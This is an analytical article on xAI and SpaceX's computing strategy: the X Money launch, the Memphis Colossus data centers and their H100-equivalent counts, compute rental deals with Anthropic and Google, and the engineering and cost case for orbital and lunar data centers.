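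X Money had contributed very little by the end of 2026. The user figures in the share sale filing stop in March, four months before the launch, so they can't show its effect. But X first offered the service to its paying members in the United States, and it had only 4.4 million paying members worldwide, less than 1% of its users. Most of them probably opened X every day already. Even if every adult in the United States used X Money daily, that would be about 270 million people, and Musk would still need more than 700 million from other countries.

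The best argument for Musk's plan is that payments and messages give people a reason to open an app when nothing is happening in the news. WeChat, the Chinese app that combines both, has more than a billion users, but hundreds of millions of people already used it to talk to their friends when it added payments in 2013. Musk wants payments and chat to create a daily habit that most people with X installed don't have. He also has to win over Americans who already use Venmo, Zelle or Cash App, and a payment app is not much use to people until their friends have it too.

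SpaceX doesn't seem to regard X Money as one of its main projects. SpaceX's *Form 10-Q* (2026), its report for the third quarter, opens with a long list of plans that its future depends on. The list names Starship, Starlink Mobile and a chip factory, but not X Money. Such lists are for investors, though, and a young payment service would be a small part of a company this size even if it were doing well.

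In October Musk announced that people would be able to send $1 by holding down the Like button on X, a feature that other payment apps would find hard to copy. Card fees make such small payments expensive, but they cost almost nothing when both people have money in the same system. Musk didn't say when the feature would arrive, who would receive the dollar, or how X would prevent people from sending one by accident. If the money went to the post's author, the feature could attract people who write or make videos for a living, though many of them already open X every day.

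## Where was the computing power to come from, on Earth and in space?

On Earth, the computing power was to come from two data center sites in and near Memphis, Tennessee, which xAI built very quickly. By December 2026, Grok's competitors were using much of the capacity and had agreed to pay SpaceX about $4 billion a month. In space, the computing power was to come first from satellites carrying AI chips and later from a factory on the Moon. SpaceX expects to launch the first of those satellites in 2028 at the earliest.

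### The Memphis claims

"Fundamental to any AI company's success is the compute advantage," Musk told staff after the live link to Memphis, using the industry's word for computing power. In *Elon Musk Reveals xAI's Insane Supercluster & SpaceX Moon Mission Secrets*, he says that xAI can install AI chips faster than anyone else, and that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has said so in many interviews. Huang is well placed to know, but he has a commercial interest because Nvidia sells xAI the chips.

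Musk said the first phase had 330,000 of Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips. A second building, with "Macroharder" painted on its roof, would add 220,000 GB300s, the newest chips of the same family. A presenter in Memphis said the finished site would have more than a gigawatt of power, and another said that 300,000 chips were available "today".

SpaceX reports in its *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a June version of the filing for its share sale, that it had the first cluster of its original site, Colossus, running in 122 days and the first cluster of the newer site, Colossus II, in 91. It compares this with about two years for a typical 100-megawatt data center. The comparison favors SpaceX, because the typical project starts on empty land, while Colossus went into an existing factory building. But even with a building ready, four months is very fast.

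Some of the speed came from gas turbines, which let xAI start without waiting for a large enough connection to the power grid. In April the NAACP, a civil rights group, and two environmental law organizations sued over the turbines at Colossus II. They argued that xAI lacked the necessary permits and that the exhaust, which contains formaldehyde, was reaching minority neighborhoods with high asthma rates. Bode and Masnick of the news site Techdirt report that the turbines had increased from 27 to 57 by June. The US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten national security. If the plaintiffs are right about the permits, xAI gained part of its lead by skipping a step its rivals have to take.

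### Did xAI have a million H100 equivalents?

xAI probably had close to a million H100 equivalents in training. Musk said it was "about to" have a million, while several of his engineers said it already did.

To convert, one divides a chip's speed by an H100's and multiplies by the number of chips. According to Nvidia's specifications, an H100 does about 990 trillion calculations a second with 16-bit numbers, which are common in training. A GB200 or GB300 does about 2,500 trillion, so it counts as roughly 2.5 H100s. In July 2025 Musk wrote that Colossus had 230,000 chips, including 30,000 GB200s. If the other 200,000 count as one H100 each and the site had not changed by February, the sum is:

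| Chips | Number | H100 equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Colossus, older chips | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Colossus, GB200 | 30,000 | 75,000 |
| Colossus II, on the day of the meeting | 300,000 | 750,000 |
| Total | 530,000 | 1,025,000 |

So the engineers' claim is right if every chip at both sites was running. With all 550,000 chips Musk described at the new site, the total would be about 1.65 million.

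How much faster a GB300 is than an H100 depends on the kind of calculation. The GB300 is especially fast with 4-bit numbers, which are less precise but often good enough for running a finished model. It does about 7.5 times as many calculations with them as an H100 does with 8-bit numbers, the smallest an H100 supports. A company could use this higher ratio to make its total look more impressive, but xAI didn't need to.

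The power figures provide a second check on the presenter's February claim of 300,000 chips. SpaceX reports that its AI computers could draw up to 0.8 gigawatts at the end of 2025 and 1 gigawatt at the end of March, compared with 0.3 a year earlier. The increase, presumably mostly from Colossus II, was 0.5 gigawatts by December and 0.7 by March. A Blackwell chip needs about 2 kilowatts, including its share of networking and cooling, so the added power was enough for 250,000 chips in December and 350,000 in March, a range that includes the presenter's figure.

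Those numbers come from the company. Epoch AI, which studies data centers through satellite images, estimated in January that the cooling equipment at Colossus II could handle only about 350 megawatts. That is enough for 175,000 chips, which would bring the total for both sites to about 700,000 H100 equivalents. The site was growing quickly, so the total in February was most likely between 700,000 and a million. In November Epoch AI still treated Colossus II as the largest AI data center in the world.

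### Why a large cluster can be hard to use

A million H100 equivalents at two sites are less useful for training than a million at one. In a large training run, all the chips work on one step, exchange results, and then start the next step together, so having some slower chips or a slow connection between sites delays every step.

If every chip gets the same amount of work in a step, and an H100 takes 2.5 times as long as a GB200 to finish, the GB200s are idle 60% of the time. Engineers can give the faster chips more work, but this complicates software that already has to handle burned-out chips and failing links.

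xAI seems to have had this problem. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report that SpaceX ran into delays in communication and mismatched chips when it tried to connect Colossus to its other data centers. The article's headline gives this as the reason SpaceX rented the site out. That may be part of the reason, but it can't be all of it, because the deal with Anthropic also covered capacity at Colossus II.

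### Renting to rivals

SpaceX signed its first agreement with Anthropic in May 2026, three months after Musk told staff that all of this capacity would train "the models that you experience". The filing, quoted by Willison (2026), mentions the agreement alongside Grok 5, which was then training at Colossus II. A month later, SpaceX announced a deal with Google. By October, SpaceX and Anthropic had signed further agreements and amended earlier ones.

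The table gives the main terms. The enlarged Anthropic deal's terms come from Anthropic's share sale filing, as reported in 凤凰网's *马斯克承认AI研发落后对手* (2026). The Google terms come from The Straits Times' *SpaceX inks $38.7 billion computing power deal with Google* (2026) (the headline is in Singapore dollars) and Kowalski's *Musk Says Google Wants More SpaceX Compute* (2026).

| | Anthropic, May | Anthropic, by October | Google |
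|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion at full capacity | $920 million |
| End date | May 2029 | 2029 | June 2029 |
| Total if it runs to the end | About $45 billion | Up to $120.5 billion | About $30 billion |
| Early exit | Either side, 90 days' notice | Either side, 90 days' notice after initial terms ending in January and March 2027 | Google, 90 days' notice from 2027 |

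SpaceX expected to deliver the last of Anthropic's capacity in December. The two customers would then together pay about $48 billion a year, more than two and a half times SpaceX's 2025 revenue. In June, when the total was much smaller, Morales (2026) noted in *Google signs $920M monthly compute deal with SpaceX* that data center income was already on course to exceed what the whole company had earned in 2025. By November the AI division was bringing in more than half of SpaceX's revenue, according to the New York Times report that 凤凰网 summarizes.

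Google will pay $920 million a month for roughly 110,000 Nvidia chips, according to Tech Times' *Google Will Pay SpaceX $920 Million A Month For Nvidia GPU Capacity* (2026). That is about $8,400 per chip a month, or $11.50 an hour. If Anthropic pays the same price, its $3.1 billion rents about 370,000 chips. The two customers would then have about 480,000 chips, nearly as many as the two Memphis sites combined had at the time of the meeting.

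Grok still had plenty of chips. Musk has said that SpaceX has since added more than a million. He did not say how many H100s they are equivalent to, and the number available to Grok depends on the price Anthropic pays. But SpaceX apparently rents out about a third to a half of its chips. It also rents some computing power from other companies, under contracts it can't cancel.

Anthropic's original rent would take over 16 months to cover the $20.5 billion of capital investments that SpaceX's AI division made between January 2025 and March 2026. That is a very good return, but only if the customers stay. Morningstar concluded that SpaceX could earn back its investment in under a month. Its article *A deleted disclosure in SpaceX’s IPO filing* describes an early draft that gave the cost of the first Colossus II clusters as $2.7 million per megawatt, about a quarter of what is normal. At that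 price, one month of the rent would pay for more than 460 megawatts, but the figure almost certainly excludes the chips, which cost far more than the building around them.

Anthropic and Google can leave fairly soon, so the headline figure of $120.5 billion is a maximum. Anthropic can give notice in early 2027. There was no sign that either customer would leave, and Musk had said before Kowalski's article that Google wanted more capacity. But SpaceX was planning to spend another $74 billion on data centers in Arizona and Texas, which will take far longer to pay for than the 90 days' notice its customers must give.

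### "Sell compute because we can't compete"

In August Musk briefly renamed a group chat of several hundred SpaceX AI engineers "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete". The New York Times reported this on 23 November after seeing internal messages, and other outlets repeated the report, including IBTimes UK in *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat* (2026). Musk also made some engineers explain every week why they needed their chips. He warned that he might fire anyone who wasted them while the company was behind, and called such waste a betrayal of the team.

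The name was partly a taunt. Musk told Cursor's staff around the same time that he wasn't used to losing, and he may have wanted to goad his engineers into working harder. The name also fairly described the choice he faced. A chip that trains Grok might lead to more subscriptions in a year, while the same chip brings in about $8,400 a month from Google immediately. *Musk turns to selling rivals compute as AI efforts stagnate* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Musk pressed technical staff to care more about revenue per chip than about test scores.

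By that standard, several of the projects presented in February did badly. SpaceX cut most of the Imagine team and, according to Kitson, moved people from Digital Optimus, the joint project with Tesla, to Grok. In September it ended its "AI tutoring programme", probably the group of specialists who judged Grok's answers.

### What the deals imply for Musk's premise

The deals are good evidence that an AI company needs a lot of computing power. Anthropic and Google make better models than SpaceX, yet they were willing to pay a direct competitor billions of dollars a month for more chips. Anthropic became Musk's largest customer even though he had publicly called its chatbot "misanthropic and evil" (IBTimes UK, *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, 2026).

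But the deals are evidence against the idea that having the most computing power makes a company the leader. In the spring of 2026, xAI had the largest training site in the world, yet its models ranked below those of several companies with smaller sites. Total capacity may matter more than the size of the largest site, and Google in particular has a great many chips of its own across many locations. If so, the idea could still be right, but Musk's case for xAI would be weaker, because it rested on the size of the Memphis cluster.

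Renting chips to Anthropic also didn't cause xAI to fall behind. Michael Nicolls had already written in an April memo that xAI was behind, a month before the first Anthropic deal. Grok made its biggest gains over the summer, when Anthropic was already using part of the Memphis sites. If a shortage of chips had been the main thing holding Grok back, it should have improved more slowly once SpaceX rented some of them out. xAI probably had more chips than its researchers could use well.

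If SpaceX's researchers find a method that needs far more computing power, the company can use the 90-day clause to end the Anthropic agreements in 2027 and take back the chips for Grok. Until then, Anthropic's rent pays for new data centers. This plan would make sense for a company that expects to catch up later, but it is harder to reconcile with Musk's reported view that SpaceX has to build uncontrollable AI before anyone else does. Anthropic was already ahead, and it now has the use of several hundred thousand SpaceX chips.

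### A hundred gigawatts a year in orbit

Musk ended the meeting by talking about space. He said SpaceX would launch orbital data centers "at the 100 to 200 gigawatt per year level", and that he saw a path to launching "maybe" a terawatt (1,000 gigawatts) a year from Earth. The Memphis sites together had about 1 gigawatt, so Musk was proposing to launch at least a hundred times as much every year.

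SpaceX assumes that its satellites will provide over 100 kilowatts of computing power per tonne. At 100 kilowatts, 100 gigawatts weighs a million tonnes. Everything would go up on Starship, the large reusable rocket that SpaceX is still testing. The number of launches depends on how much each one carries:

| Payload per launch | Launches a year | Launches a day |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tonnes, the current design | 10,000 | 27 |
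| 150 tonnes | 6,667 | 18 |
| 200 tonnes, planned for later versions | 5,000 | 14 |

SpaceX launched 170 rockets in 2025, carrying 2,213 tonnes. By March 2026 it had put about 7,400 tonnes into orbit in total, and the plan requires 135 times that every year. To add a terawatt of computing power a year, a Starship carrying 150 tonnes would have to take off every eight minutes.

These numbers are enormous but physically possible, and SpaceX has increased its launches faster than almost anyone expected. A fleet of dozens of rockets could be enough if each flew several times a day, as SpaceX intends, but no one has yet flown an orbital rocket that often.

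The assumption of 100 kilowatts per tonne may be harder to meet. On Earth, a rack of 72 GB200 chips draws about 120 kilowatts and weighs about 1.4 tonnes, so the rack alone is slightly too heavy. SpaceX would have to strip it down and add solar panels, radiators, communications and engines without exceeding one tonne per 100 kilowatts.

The supply of chips is another limit. Adding 100 gigawatts a year would require 50 million chips a year at 2 kilowatts each, almost a hundred times as many as xAI had in Memphis in February. SpaceX plans to make its own chips with Tesla and Intel in a project called Terafab, which has a long-term goal of a terawatt of chips a year. But SpaceX told investors that neither partner is obliged to stay and that the companies have not settled timelines or spending.

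### What sunlight is worth

SpaceX wants to use orbits that follow the line between day and night, where the Sun almost never sets. It says a solar panel there produces more than five times as much energy as one on the ground. This is about right, because sunlight above the atmosphere delivers 1,360 watts per square meter almost all the time, while a good site on Earth averages perhaps 250, including nights and cloudy periods.

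However, electricity is a small part of what AI computing costs. The 110,000 chips that Google rents need roughly 220 megawatts. At 6 cents per kilowatt-hour, that power costs less than $10 million a month, or about 1% of Google's payment. Electricity is a larger share of SpaceX's own costs, because the payment includes SpaceX's profit, but free sunlight still can't save the company very much.

The better argument for space is that it avoids waiting. US electricity generation grew by less than 3% a year between 2023 and 2025, and a new data center can take years to get a grid connection. Satellites have their own power supply and need no land or water, and only people near the launch sites breathe their exhaust. If computing power is worth as much as Google's rent suggests, having it two years earlier could justify a much higher price.

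xAI's own record weakens this argument, though. It found a gigawatt on the ground in less than two years, mostly from gas turbines and without new technology. Orbit becomes attractive once the suitable sites, turbines and permits run out, and nobody knows how many hundreds of gigawatts that would take.

### Shedding the heat

A satellite can't use air or water to carry heat away, so it has to radiate the heat as infrared light. *xAI Blasts Off* mentions cooling as one of the main objections to the plan and says it would require novel technology. The basic physics is old, and the International Space Station already cools itself this way. The difficulty is doing it on a much larger scale with very little weight.

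A surface radiates *εσT*⁴ watts per square meter, where *T* is its temperature in kelvins, *ε* is a number between 0 and 1 that describes how well the material radiates, and *σ* is 5.67 × 10⁻⁸. At 57 °C (330 kelvins), a good radiator panel gives off about 600 watts per square meter from each side, or 1,200 in total. A 100-kilowatt satellite would therefore need about 83 square meters of radiator, not counting what it needs to shed the heat it absorbs from the Sun and Earth.

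The satellite would also need about 245 square meters of solar panels if they convert 30% of the sunlight, bringing the total area of panels and radiator to 328 square meters. A one-tonne satellite could then weigh only 3 kilograms per square meter of that area, including the chips. An ordinary rooftop panel weighs more than 10 kilograms per square meter. Engineers can build much lighter panels for space, so the design may be possible, but it leaves almost no spare mass.

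A hotter radiator can be smaller, because the heat it gives off rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. Raising the temperature from 57 to 87 °C lets it give off about 40% more heat. But the chips have to be hotter than the radiator, and hotter chips fail sooner.

### Radiation, repairs and collisions

High-energy particles in space can flip bits in a chip's memory or slowly damage the chip. Google tested its own AI chips in a particle beam and reported in November 2025 that the memory, the most sensitive part, showed irregularities only after almost three times the dose Google expected over five years in orbit. That result is encouraging for low orbits, but Nvidia's chips may behave differently, and a flipped bit can spoil a long calculation even if the chip is undamaged.

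Nobody can replace a broken chip in orbit, so if 5% fail every year, only 77% still work after five years (0.95⁵). SpaceX plans to weed out weak chips by testing them on the ground and to send work to other satellites when one fails. It also admits that a satellite wears out sooner than the computers it carries, so it would have to throw away some working chips.

Training a large model in orbit would be especially difficult, since thousands of chips have to exchange results every few seconds. But a satellite can answer a user's question with its own chips, and SpaceX mentions this kind of work, called inference, as the main use. The plan would therefore take some of the load off the ground sites, while Grok's training would probably stay on Earth for a long time.

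The number of satellites is also a problem. Engadget's *The SpaceX IPO plans are now public* noted that SpaceX expects to need up to a million, subject to approvals from American and foreign regulators. If each weighed a tonne, a million would provide 100 gigawatts, enough for only the first year of Musk's plan. Each would have to weigh ten tonnes to cover ten years.

In 2025 SpaceX's Starlink satellites made over 1,000 maneuvers a day to avoid collisions. SpaceX had about 9,600 of them by March 2026. At a proportional rate, a million satellites would make more than one maneuver every second. An operator can arrange its own satellites so they rarely come near one another, but it can't do the same for debris or other companies' satellites, and each collision produces more debris.

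### The price of a launch

Whether orbital data centers can compete depends mostly on the cost of launching them. SpaceX gives the historical average as $18,500 per kilogram and the cost on the first version of its Falcon 9 rocket as $2,700. With Starship, it hopes to cut the historical figure by at least 99%, to $185 or less. At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a gigawatt weighs 10,000 tonnes:

| | Cost per gigawatt |
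|---|---|
| Launch at $2,700 per kilogram | $27 billion |
| Launch at $185 per kilogram | $1.85 billion |
| Construction at Colossus II, from the draft filing | $2.7 billion |

At the target price, launching a data center would cost less than building one in Memphis, but at the Falcon 9 price it would cost ten times as much. SpaceX would also have to pay for the satellites and replace them every few years. Google's researchers similarly estimated in 2025 that launch prices would have to fall to about $200 per kilogram, which might happen by the mid-2030s, before launching a data center would cost about as much as powering one on the ground.

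SpaceX acknowledges in its filing that AI satellites "need full Starship reusability to be economically compelling". Starship had made 12 test flights by June, and the twelfth led to another accident investigation.

### What anyone has tested

The start-up Starcloud has run AI in orbit on a tiny scale. According to The Next Web, it launched an Nvidia H100 chip in November 2025 and used it a month later to run Google's language model Gemma. It was also the first to train a language model in orbit. Starcloud planned to launch a 200-kilowatt satellite in October 2026. Google also plans test satellites with the imaging company Planet Labs, under the name Project Suncatcher.

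SpaceX's filing told investors that no one had "operated or attempted to operate orbital AI compute", although Starcloud had done so six months earlier. Perhaps SpaceX's lawyers meant whole data centers. Starcloud's single H100 shows that a modern AI chip can work in orbit, but it needs less than a kilowatt, so it provides little evidence about cooling 100 kilowatts.

Musk has sounded much more confident about computing in space than SpaceX has. He told SpaceX employees that the AI satellite was "actually much simpler than a Starlink satellite", and Reuters reports that he called AI in space a "no-brainer". In a filing, SpaceX warned investors that its orbital computing "may not achieve commercial viability". Such warnings are routine, but even in a passage meant to attract investors, SpaceX described orbital computing as extremely difficult and said it was the only company that could soon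 do it at scale. That is hard to reconcile with Musk's "much simpler", and the filing is probably more accurate.

The timetable has also become a little less ambitious. At the time of the merger, SpaceX said that space data centers would be cost-effective within two to three years, or by early 2029 at the latest. The June filing puts the first satellite launches "as early as 2028". To meet the original estimate, the satellites would have to be more cost-effective than data centers on the ground almost as soon as they reached orbit. Space Insider's *Orbital AI Infrastructure* concludes that the plan depends on unproven engineering and launch costs, but that the rental deals show the demand exists.

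### The lunar factory

To go "beyond a mere terawatt per year", Musk said, "you have to go to the moon". Factories there would build the satellites, and a mass driver would throw them into deep space.

In the transcript, Musk then says that the Moon would allow "a thousand gigawatts or more per year", which can't be what he meant. A thousand gigawatts is a terawatt, the amount he had just said might be possible from Earth, and he had promised to go "several orders of magnitude" further. He most likely said, or meant to say, a thousand terawatts. When SpaceX announced the merger eight days earlier, it gave a figure of 500 to 1,000 terawatts a year for the Moon.

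The Moon suits such an electromagnetic track because there is no air to slow or burn the cargo and because gravity is weak. A satellite leaves the Moon for good at about 2.4 kilometers per second, less than a quarter of the speed it would need to leave Earth. The length of the track is *v*²/2*a*, where *v* is the final speed and *a* the acceleration. At 100 times Earth's gravity, or 981 meters per second squared:

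2,400² / (2 × 981) ≈ 2,900 meters

So a track of about 3 kilometers is enough, and the ride takes two and a half seconds. Well-packed electronics can survive the acceleration, since those in guided artillery shells withstand far more. Thin solar panels would have to stay folded until after launch. Launching one tonne takes only about 800 kilowatt-hours, but delivering that energy during the ride requires an average power of more than a gigawatt, so the track would need a very large energy store beside it.

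The mass driver is therefore the more believable half of the plan. Quartz points out that the "factory" could be anything from a small shed that assembles imported parts to a complete industry that mines and refines its own materials. A shed would not help much, because rockets would still have to carry the parts from Earth. Lunar soil contains silicon, aluminum and iron, so a factory could in principle make panels, frames and radiators from it. Chips would be much harder to make. A thousand terawatts a year would require 500 billion chips at 2 kilowatts each. Importing that many would hardly be practical, but chips are among the most complex products in the world, and no one has ever manufactured anything on the Moon.

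At 100 kilowatts per tonne, a thousand terawatts of satellites would weigh 10 billion tonnes, about five times the world's annual steel production. The mass drivers would have to launch more than 300 tonnes every second. Conger and Mac noted that Musk did not explain how SpaceX would build any of this, and that in 2016 he had promised a first cargo flight to Mars by 2018.

### A millionth of the Sun

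Musk's reason for these plans was that Earth is too small. He said that a millionth of the Sun's energy would be "roughly a million times" what civilization uses now. The actual multiple is about 20 million. The Sun gives off about 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, so a millionth is 3.8 × 10²⁰ watts, while humanity uses about 2 × 10¹³ watts, counting all fuels as well as electricity.

He also said that humanity uses about 1% of Earth's potential energy. If he meant the sunlight that reaches the planet, the share is closer to 0.01%. The lower figure would weaken his argument, because Earth would have about a hundred times more room for growth than he suggested, although covering much of the planet with solar panels would be a terrible idea.

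Even if Musk added a thousand terawatts a year, he would need about 380,000 years to reach a millionth of the Sun's energy, and the early satellites would have worn out long before then. He must be assuming that the factories build more factories. If lunar production started at that rate and doubled every year, reaching the target would take about 19 years. The Moon has more than enough material for this, but the argument then depends entirely on the yearly doubling, and no industry has ever copied itself without outside supplies.

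SpaceX has tied part of Musk's pay to a goal of this kind. According to *SpaceX S-1 Filing* (2026), he receives about 302 million shares, worth around $154 billion, if orbital data centers deliver 100 terawatts of computing power a year and SpaceX reaches a value of about $6.6 trillion. A hundred terawatts is five times all the energy humanity uses and a hundred times what Musk thinks SpaceX could launch from Earth in a year, so by his own account he would need the lunar factory to earn the award.
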